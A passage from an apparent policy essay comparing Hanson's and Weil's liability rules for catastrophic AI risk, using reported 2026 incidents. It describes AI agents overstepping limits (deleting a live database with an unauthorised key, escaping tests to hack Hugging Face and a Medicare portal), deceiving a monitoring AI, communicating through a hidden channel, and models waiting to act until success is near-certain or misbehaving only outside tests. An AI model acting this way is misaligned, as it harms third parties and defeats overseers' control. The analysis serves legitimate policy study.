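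Firms might also prevent the incidents that people notice without removing the danger. Weil accepts that this could happen under his version of the rule, and wants punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In Anthropic's experiment with a model that learned to cheat, the usual safety training made the model behave well in chats but not on longer tasks. A firm that relied on such training could meet fewer of Hanson's conditions in everyday use while its AI remained just as dangerous elsewhere.

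### Who receives the money

In a note added to his post in June 2024, Hanson wrote that the victims should receive not much more than "D" and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Since D is the total bill, he presumably meant H, the harm they suffered. He gives no reason, but an obvious one is that if victims kept everything, someone who lost $10 million to an AI that met all eight conditions would receive $2.8 billion, and people might try to become victims. Weil similarly considers paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

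The owner pays the same total either way, so in principle the deterrent is just as strong. But splitting the damages makes private settlements very attractive. If the total is $88 million and the victims would receive $10 million of it, they might accept $20 million to drop the case quietly. They would get twice as much as in court and the owner would save $68 million, but nobody else would learn what happened. To prevent this, a court might have to approve settlements, or the fund might need its own right to sue.

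### Yudkowsky's reaction

One of Hanson's readers expected people who believe in foom to reject the rule. He said they think a sufficiently smart AI could easily fool people and would wait to act until it was sure to succeed. Its chance of success might rise from even to almost certain very quickly, so there would be few failed attempts to punish. The reply cited Yudkowsky's comment that he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

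Yudkowsky did not say how much the rule would help, and worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition. According to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the institute where Yudkowsky works, told Canadian legislators that liability can be a useful tool but does not resolve his larger concerns. So people who fear foom can support the rule without thinking it removes the need for a pause.

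### McCluskey's forecast

The blogger Peter McCluskey came to prefer Hanson's rule to any likely pause or ban. In *Foom Liability*, he proposes requiring the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guesses that liability would give developers only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst accidents. But he is not very worried about a company that believes its own AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worries more about an overconfident company whose insurer sees a 5% chance of a minor war, when the real risk includes extinction. Such a company might ignore warnings about extinction but still respond to the price of insurance.

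McCluskey imagines an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but is shut down before it clearly harms any innocent people. He thinks the penalty should be around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson's rule might impose no penalty, because it requires a victim. Even if a court found some trivial harm and ruled that all eight conditions were met, the penalty would be only about $256 million with M at $1 million and F at 2. To reach $10 billion, M would have to be about $39 million, which would also greatly increase the penalty for the office assistant's mistake.

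He then describes five ways the rule might work out, assuming countries have agreed to require strict liability for accidents resembling foom. He says the probabilities he gives these outcomes reflect vague intuitions.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to cover the research, and courts award ever larger damages. |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large companies delay risky training, but startups find ways around the requirement. Safety researchers gain perhaps one to five years, though more reckless developers may build the first powerful AIs. |
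| Goldilocks | 10% | Insurance is unaffordable at first and then becomes cheaper. AI arrives a year or two later, and companies do more safety research. |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a few big companies can afford insurance. The world is slightly safer, but those companies have more power. |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | AI is so profitable that companies carry on regardless of the cost of insurance. |

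The leaky ban is the most likely because it is hard to define which software might foom. McCluskey compares it with the rules for taxis and hotels, which Uber and Airbnb avoided because they weren't quite taxi or hotel companies. His example of a permanent ban is small aircraft, where he blames liability for holding back innovation. He also worries that some countries would allow insurers that could not really pay, and that China might see the rule as an attempt to keep it out of the AI industry.

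McCluskey gives the first two outcomes, both of which he calls bans, a combined probability of 60%. If he is right, the rule would probably delay AI considerably even if foom was never likely, and Hanson hoped to avoid such a delay. Almost all of it would come from the insurance requirement, but without compulsory insurance the rule would not deter a company that could go bankrupt.

McCluskey gives a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, half the probability he gives to the Goldilocks outcome he hopes for. The two estimates seem consistent, because he assumes an international agreement for all the outcomes, and that agreement may never exist.

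### The rule and a pause compared

A company might want to train an AI agent to improve its code for training other AIs. Under the pause proposed in March 2023, the company would have to wait six months if the agent was more powerful than GPT-4, no matter how careful the company was. After that, it could train the agent, and the pause alone would not make it pay anything extra if the agent later did harm.

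Under Hanson's rule, the company could start as soon as it had insurance. The agent would probably meet three conditions from the beginning, since it would be improving AI systems, acting as an agent and doing a wide range of tasks. If it did $10 million of harm, the company would owe $88 million with M at $1 million and F at 2. The company could halve that by restricting the agent to a narrow kind of work. Its insurer might also insist on close monitoring, because negligent monitoring would double the damages. A careless rival with the same project would face higher premiums and larger damages, while a pause would treat the two companies alike.

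If the agent never hurt anyone, the company would have paid only for its insurance and precautions, and the public would have had the benefits six months earlier. But if the agent's first harm was a catastrophe, damages would come too late, and the rule would have helped only if the threat of paying them had made the company more careful. A pause would at least have postponed the catastrophe.

A government laboratory could largely ignore the rule. Filan notes that people in the United States can generally sue the government only if it consents, and that governments don't respond to costs as profit-seeking companies do. He fears the rule would make it relatively cheaper for the government to build advanced AI itself. Governments could agree to include their own laboratories in a pause, though they would have to trust one another to comply.

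Krishnan thought the six-month pause was impossible to enforce. Hanson's rule is easier to enforce in one respect, because victims have their own reasons to sue and officials do not have to find every dangerous project. But officials would still have to find companies training AIs without insurance, so they would need to know who was running large training projects, just as they would under a pause.

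## Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Hanson designed his rule to cost little if foom is as unlikely as he thinks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is serious and wants developers to pay for all of it. Like Hanson, he combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, but he tries to calculate the punitive damages from the size of the risk.

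Weil uses "uninsurable risk" to mean the risk of harm greater than a firm and its insurers could pay for. In his AXRP interview, he said the largest insurance policies now cover around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any firm that proved it could buy more coverage.

Since nobody could collect full damages after a catastrophe that large, Weil would have courts award punitive damages for the risk beforehand, when an AI does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done a much larger one. Criminal law treats attempted murder similarly. An attacker who was trying to kill gets a longer sentence than one who was not, even if their victims have the same injuries.

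### The formula

Weil sets out his calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). The punitive damages for one victim are

*S = U × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

Weil writes N where this version has U, for "uninsurable". The change avoids confusion with Hanson's N, which counts conditions.

- **S** is the victim's punitive damages.
- **U** is the uninsurable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct. For each possible catastrophe, it is the probability multiplied by the cost, and U is the sum of these.
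- **CP** is the victim's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total harm to be expected from the system that the developer could pay for.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the victim's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- **EA** is the average elasticity for all the harms that the developer could pay for.

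CP/CT divides U among the victims in proportion to their losses. EP/EA then raises or lowers each victim's share according to how closely that victim's injury is connected with the possible catastrophe.

### The clinical trial

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools the weaker but more trusted AI that monitors it. The drug makes 100 patients ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

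Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Then U is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each patient suffered a hundredth of the total harm, and all the injuries are of the same kind, so EP/EA is 1. Each patient therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in ordinary damages, and the developer pays $2.01 billion in all.

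Weil considers this a near miss because the AI may have revealed its bad conduct early only by luck. Its only goal may have been to finish the trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do something worse, and the people who deployed this one could not have been sure which kind they had.

The rule also affects which precautions are worth paying for. Halving the expected harm to patients without reducing the risk of catastrophe saves the developer $5 million in compensation, but it still owes $2 billion in punitive damages. Halving the risk of catastrophe saves it $1 billion, even if just as many patients fall ill. However, if a precaution removed every harm a victim could sue over, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining risk, because nobody could sue to collect.

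The $2 billion total is right only if the trial was certain to go wrong in this way. If the chance had been one in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Weil's definition of CT as *expected* harm corrects for this. Expected harm would be $1 million, so each patient's share would be a tenth of U, and the developer would owe $20 billion if the trial went wrong.

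But Weil also writes that juries can find CT by estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That would bring the total back to $2 billion and leave most of the risk unpaid for. His definition fits better with his claim in *Noema* magazine that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. That claim holds only if the damages from the near misses add up to the harm of a whole catastrophe.

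### Elasticity

In Weil's example, the elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk. If the precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10% is a fifth of 50%.

Suppose the clinical-trial AI also made billing errors that cost a hospital $10 million. Making the AI honest with patients would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so that elasticity might be 1. Better arithmetic would do much less, so the elasticity for the billing errors might be 0.2. The average is 0.6. Without the elasticity term, each harm would account for half of U, or $1 billion. With it, the patients' cases account for about $1.67 billion and the hospital's for about $330 million.

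If the billing errors are the only harm and the jury averages only over harms that happened, EP and EA are both 0.2, the fraction is 1, and the developer owes the full $2 billion for a bookkeeping fault. To avoid this, EA has to cover the harms the system might have caused. Weil describes it this way in the interview, where he compares the injury with a "generic harm" from the same system. But the jury then has to judge precautions against injuries that nobody suffered.

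### The same case under Hanson's rule

The AI in the clinical trial plausibly meets three of Hanson's eight conditions, because it acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people intentionally. With M at $1 million, the developer would owe $11 million × F³, or $88 million at F = 2. F would have to be about 5.7 to reach Weil's total of $2.01 billion.

An F that high would have strange results in other cases. The owner of the AI office assistant that deleted $10,000 worth of records would owe about $33 million. If an AI did $10 million of harm and met all eight conditions, its owner would owe about $12 trillion.

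To apply Hanson's formula, a court needs to know how much the victims lost and which of the eight conditions helped cause the loss. These are facts about the past, even if the two sides dispute them. The court doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because lawmakers made a rough guess at it for every case when they chose M and F. To apply Weil's formula, a court has to estimate the probability and cost of events that did not happen, and how much various precautions would have reduced that probability.

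Weil's formula can distinguish cases that Hanson's treats alike. Suppose two AIs each deceive patients and do $10 million of harm, but one is too weak to do much else and has only a 0.0002% risk of causing a catastrophe. Its developer would owe $2 million in punitive damages and the other developer $2 billion, while Hanson's rule would charge both the same. However, if a jury overestimated the weaker system's risk a thousandfold, its developer would owe a thousand times too much in punitive damages.

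### Malice or recklessness

American courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. A developer is reckless if it knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Most of the cases Weil has in mind would not qualify, because strict liability covers careful developers too.

Weil thinks this requirement is a mistake. Like Hanson, he thinks punitive damages should mainly make up for harms that go unpenalised, which can occur without malice. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s, but courts did not adopt it. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and on that view it is wrong to punish someone who was careful.

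Current law might still allow punitive damages against some developers. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues for negligence over strict liability in AI cases. But he thinks punitive damages might well be justified if a victim proved that a developer knew of a highly significant risk of misbehaviour and released the model anyway. It is unclear whether a 0.2% risk of catastrophe would count as highly significant. Courts have had little reason to decide how small a chance of enormous harm a careful person may ignore.

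Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent and would require a change throughout tort law. Weil also thinks it would be odd for judges to make this change only for AI. A state legislature could make it by statute, which he considers much more likely.

### The constitutional limit

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under due process. In 1996 it threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man whose BMW had lost $4,000 in value. In 2003 it wrote that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's patients would receive 200 times their compensatory damages.

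If a court cut the punitive award to nine times compensation, the developer would owe $90 million instead of $2 billion. The $90 million equals the expected cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe with a probability of about 1 in 11,000, so the developer would pay nothing extra for any risk above that. Hanson's rule has less trouble with such a limit in mild cases. At F = 2, the $88 million bill includes $78 million beyond the harm, or 7.8 times compensation. With all eight conditions, that rises to about 280 times compensation.

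Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million award to a company that had lost only $19,000, partly because the scheme against it could have cost it millions. But in 2007 the Court said that potential harm counts in this way only if it is harm to the person suing, and almost all of U is potential harm to other people.

Weil thinks a statute might remove much of this difficulty, because one purpose of the limit is to give defendants fair notice of what they might have to pay. But in 2007 the Court also objected that a defendant cannot answer claims on behalf of people who are not in court, and notice would not solve that. Weil could reply that he would punish developers for taking a risk, not for injuring absent victims, and that juries may already consider danger to the public when they judge how bad a defendant's conduct was. The Court might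 not accept that as a reason for $2 billion in punitive damages.

### Estimating U in court

Weil suggests that expert witnesses could use model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI can do and tends to do. For each route to a catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and another to estimate the probability that a capable system would take it. If there is a 20% chance that the AI could carry out a devastating cyberattack, and a 1% chance that it would if it could, the combined probability is 0.2%. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that route alone gives the $2 billion in Weil's example. He treats the sum over all tested routes as a lower bound, because testers may have missed some. He would also have experts look at signs such as resistance to being shut down and a tendency to collude with other AIs.

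The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or deployed the system. The later failure complicates this because it suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought. It also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil says that evaluators may use the failure to choose which routes to catastrophe to study, but not to change their probabilities. Yet he also argues that juries are better placed than regulators to judge a system because the way it failed reveals something about its risk. These positions are compatible if jurors use the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known beforehand, which may be hard when they have just heard from injured patients.

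The cost of a catastrophe is also disputable. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would add $80 billion to U. But in almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of the person's life to that person. They cover losses such as medical bills, suffering and the losses of surviving relatives. Weil points out that, on a strictly logical reading, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. He doubts courts would be so literal, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

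Weil does not think juries have to be accurate, as long as they are not biased in one direction. Suppose nine juries out of ten put the risk at 0.002% and the tenth puts it at 2%. The nine would each award $20 million and the tenth would award $20 billion, for an average of about $2 billion. A company that could pay any award would face the right incentive, but one that would go bankrupt well before $20 billion would face a much weaker incentive.

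Trout expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. He also doubts that developers could tell from them what to fix, and suggests that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He would have developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, though honest experts could still be wrong. Developers would owe the fee whether or not a near miss happened, which is an advantage over Weil's plan. Weil's general reply is that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information.

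Developers may also avoid collecting the evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. Under Weil's plan, a company that tested its model for deception would produce the numbers that plaintiffs need. Weil's standard includes what a developer *should* have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. Still, experts would find it hard to estimate U for a model that nobody tested before release.

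### Bills and lawsuits

Weil's paper first appeared as a draft in January 2024. Ramakrishnan lists it as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil still proposes punitive damages. He was due to present them, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026) for February 2026.

Legislators have shown more interest in strict liability. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which follows one from 2025, would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI does something that would be negligent, criminal or otherwise wrongful if a human adult did it. The rule applies only if no user or intermediary intended the conduct or negligently caused it. In the clinical trial, the AI's deception would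 probably make its developer liable for the patients' $10 million. But the bill has no clause on punitive damages, so the developer would pay nothing for the risk of catastrophe unless the patients could meet the usual test of malice or recklessness.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology industry group TechNet, objected that holding developers liable regardless of care would remove their incentive to invest in safety. But a developer who must pay for every injury saves money by preventing them, so it still has an incentive to take any precaution that works. According to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), the bill went to committee in February, and the tracker showed no further progress by April.

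The Future of Life Institute (2026), which had called for the six-month pause in 2023, published a model bill in July 2026 that would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced AI. The bill would allow private lawsuits and class actions, and let state attorneys general seek civil penalties.

Victims have also begun to sue. Ramakrishnan describes a first wave of cases about the models behind chatbots, including several in which families blame a chatbot for a suicide. He expects any punitive damages in such cases to depend on how outrageous the judge and jury find the company's conduct. This is the traditional approach, which Weil wants to replace.

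Weil told AXRP that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that some of the state legislators he had spoken to feared opposition from the technology lobby. But he thinks politicians may someday seriously consider a ban or moratorium on AI. Making developers pay for the harm and risk they cause would then look like the milder choice, and he wants the details worked out before then.

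## Whether smaller harms would come before a catastrophe

Hanson and Weil would both make developers pay only after an AI has hurt somebody. Their plans can reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if smaller, related harms usually come first, and only if developers expect them to. Hanson thinks this is plausible, and Weil agrees that his own plan depends on it.

### Partial versions of a disaster

Hanson's argument rests on how many things must go wrong before foom can happen. An AI might meet five or six of the seven conditions and do some damage without killing everyone. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, for every case that meets all seven there will be, on average, seven that meet exactly six and 21 that meet exactly five. A company that expected to pay for the damage in those 28 cases would have good reason to take precautions, and some of those precautions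 would also make the worst case less likely.

The ratio is much lower if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose an AI that makes a leap in self-improvement has a 90% chance of meeting each of the other six conditions, and an AI that doesn't make the leap meets none of them. Then for every three cases that meet all seven conditions, two meet exactly six. Even counting every case that meets some but not all of the conditions, there is less than one for each catastrophe.

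This weakens Hanson's claim that his liability rule suits any estimate of the risk. He thinks foom is improbable partly because its conditions rarely occur together, and if so, there should be many near misses. Someone who thinks foom is likely because each condition leads to the next should expect few near misses, and the rule would help least if they are right.

A partial version of the catastrophe must also hurt someone before anybody owes damages. One reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias thought that harms of a suitable size would be rare. Either people would stop the AI before it hurt anyone, or the damage would be enormous, as with a bioweapon that killed half the population, and the company would go bankrupt whatever formula set the damages. A reader also argued that a developer would want to stop anyway after an event alarming enough to convince it that AI would probably kill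 everyone. On this argument, damages could change behaviour only after events that some people do not find alarming.

### An AI that waits

Boiler explosions are accidents, but an AI that wanted to seize power could choose when to try. If it expected only one chance, it might avoid smaller attempts that people would notice.

If a takeover needed many uncertain steps, developers could make AI fairly safe by adding more barriers, such as extra kill switches. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that people who fear foom doubt this would work, because they expect a clever enough AI to deceive its way past the barriers and hold back until it is nearly certain to win.

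If AIs act when they have a 50% chance of success, there will be one failure for every success, but if they wait for a 99% chance, there will be only one for every 99 successes. Weil suggests that damages for near misses could cover harms a thousand times the largest insurable sum, which would require a thousand near misses for each catastrophe. If AIs waited for a 99% chance, there would be about 0.01 near misses for each catastrophe, or a hundred-thousandth as many.

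If AI progress is gradual, AIs might spend years able to make a serious attempt but unlikely to succeed, and some would probably try. In a foom, that period might last days. So the near-miss premise depends partly on the pace of progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008.

But waiting can be risky for an AI as well. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success this month and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that its developer will have replaced it by then. Waiting gives it a 6% chance overall, hardly better than acting now. If the chance of replacement is only 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance and is clearly better. An AI that expected its successor to share its aims might not mind being replaced.

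AIs may also misjudge their chances, since none will have tried before. If there are many AIs, one impatient AI could expose the others, especially if they all had the same training. None of this helps if the first AI able to succeed is also a good judge of when to act.

Weil accepts that his plan would work badly if warnings are rare, or if AI company leaders expect them to be, because a developer that foresees no small harms doesn't expect to pay damages for them. He is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about such a risk. One critic asked him whether an AI might take control before the courts could settle a complicated case in the middle of a disaster. Slow courts can still deter a company, unless it expects everything to have changed by the time of the judgment.

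### Alarms, injuries and warnings

An AI can frighten its developers without hurting anyone. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and engineers stop it in time, they learn something important, but nobody has a loss to sue over, so the company would pay nothing under either Hanson's plan or Weil's.

An AI can also do serious harm that has little to do with a takeover. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Courts can award damages for such injuries, but teaching a chatbot to respond better to a suicidal teenager would do little to keep an agent inside its test environment.

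Hanson and Weil care most about harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Whether a harm belongs in this group can depend on how people prevent it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it on its own initiative. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database.

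PocketOS could keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. It could then recover from the next deletion in an afternoon, but the agent would be just as likely to use a key that nobody had given it. The developer could instead make its agents ask before using such keys, which would prevent the deletion and also remove a habit that could be dangerous in a more capable AI.

A company facing large damages would choose the cheapest remedy, which might well be the spare copies. If it did, the warnings would stop but the catastrophic risk would remain. Weil concedes this danger and relies on the elasticity term in his formula to address it, but that works only while some harm remains for a court to assess. One of his critics would like a policy that discourages every bad outcome except the small, early ones that give warning, but it is hard to see how one policy could do both.

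### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests on experimental models without the filters meant to stop dangerous cyber activity. According to a legal complaint summarised in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

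According to the complaint, the agents were after data that would help them score better in the test. METR, which investigated the attack independently in August 2026, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents do not seem to have been seeking money or power.

The harm seems to have been moderate. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, says Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other models, applications and software packages. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue. He wanted OpenAI to hand over the complete record of the agents' actions and provide $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's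 *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The $100 million was an opening demand, so it is a poor measure of the loss.

OpenAI did not discover the attack on its own. Hugging Face disclosed the breach and went to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, and it took ten days for the culprit to become clear, according to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it.

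Hanson's reader expected events like this to be rare. This one had a real victim and a loss that a large company could easily pay.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get private data from one agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

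OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of past runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, another 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said at first that the government believed no personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The losses are therefore mostly the time officials spent investigating and repairing the portal. A court might treat that as a small compensable harm, or it might find no harm worth compensating. If it found none,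 OpenAI would owe nothing under Hanson's rule, even though the event was alarming.

In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Albanese has since promised to make companies report such incidents immediately. Reports of Australia's response mention planned laws but no claim for damages.

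### How many of Hanson's conditions held

For most of Hanson's eight conditions, the public evidence leaves room for argument.

| Condition | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Acting as an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Wide range of tasks | Probably | Probably |
| Intentional deception | Arguable, because the agents used a hidden channel | No public evidence |
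| Negligent monitoring | Arguable, because OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim | Arguable, because OpenAI took 54 days to record it |
| Values changing greatly | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Fighting owners for control | Arguable, because the agents escaped from their test environment | Doubtful |
| Stealing property | Probably, because the agents used stolen login details | Arguable, because the agent copied non-public files |

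The Hugging Face attack met between three and six conditions. With $10 million of harm and the settings from the earlier examples, Hanson's formula would set liability at $88 million for three conditions and $704 million for six. Lawyers would argue hardest over whether the agents fought their owners for control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI could answer that agents trying to raise a test score are not trying to free themselves.

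The order of events supports Hanson's premise. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May. They got into the Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face on a much larger scale in July. But OpenAI found the June break-in only after the July attack, so the break-in could not serve as a warning. California alleges that in the weeks before July the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

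### Anthropic, Meta and a government laboratory

Anthropic's models broke into other companies too, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during wrongly configured tests, some as far back as April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. The models were acting as agents and could do a wide range of tasks. Negligence is another condition to argue about, since Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and took up to three months to tell the public.

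After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

LawAI reports that by 24 August, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain their agents. The Institute is part of the British government, so Hanson's liability rule would have little effect on it. The known cases may be a small part of the total. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents behaving badly.

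### Claims and lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group in New York, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September 2026, suing OpenAI in a California court. It asked for an order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering computers without permission, but not for damages. The agents had not attacked LASST. To show that it had a right to sue, the group said it had diverted staff and money to respond to the attack. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

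At the time, this appeared to be the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for what its rogue AIs did. If so, nobody had yet publicly sued Anthropic over its breaches. LASST relies partly on a 2025 California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. It wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging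 Face Hack* (2026). A coalition of other attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims.

The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum, but it would still be unrelated to the size of the danger, which Hanson and Weil both want damages to reflect.

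Hanson's rule relies on victims to sue, but Hugging Face, the main victim here, preferred to negotiate. It might have sued if a formula had offered it a large award. Its attacker also eventually came forward, whereas Free Systems expects cases in which the agent runs on a freely available model, hosted anonymously, and the victim cannot find out whom to sue.

### Warnings that stay private

According to California's complaint, as SGGP reports it, OpenAI had made public only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have hurt nobody. Reuters adds that AI companies have often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

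Fear of punitive damages under a rule like Hanson's or Weil's cannot explain the silence, because no such rule was in force. Embarrassment and ordinary legal risk may have been enough to cause it, and larger damages would be another reason to keep quiet.

Larger damages might also affect how companies describe the incidents that become public. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under Weil's plan, punitive damages depend on how great a danger the smaller harm revealed, so a victim's lawyer would read that statement to the jury. A company that knew this would probably use milder language.

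Some of OpenAI's changes since then should make concealment harder. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents even when their importance is uncertain. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests and gets an alert when one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. The federal government did not hear about the Medicare portal break-in for 83 days.

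### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The reported reason for the decision was alarming test results, not harm to anyone. Neither liability plan would have made OpenAI pay for those results. The company may still have been thinking about liability, since it could expect lawsuits if a released model misbehaved, and it was already under investigation over Hugging Face. It may equally have been worried about its reputation, its customers or the danger itself.

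Hanson could fairly cite this as an example of owners testing a profitable AI, noticing a problem and acting in time. But the tests caught a model that misbehaved where its developers could see it. Suppose that out of 100 models, 90 are harmless, eight misbehave openly and two behave well until they predict they can misbehave without being caught or stopped. Testing removes the eight. The public then sees 92 models and no incidents, even though the two most dangerous models remain.

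Retraining could make this worse. A company that kept adjusting a model until it passed the tests might fix the fault, or might teach the model to misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover. The second happened in an Anthropic experiment, when researchers relied on the usual safety training to correct a model that had learned to cheat.

### AIs that would leave no trace

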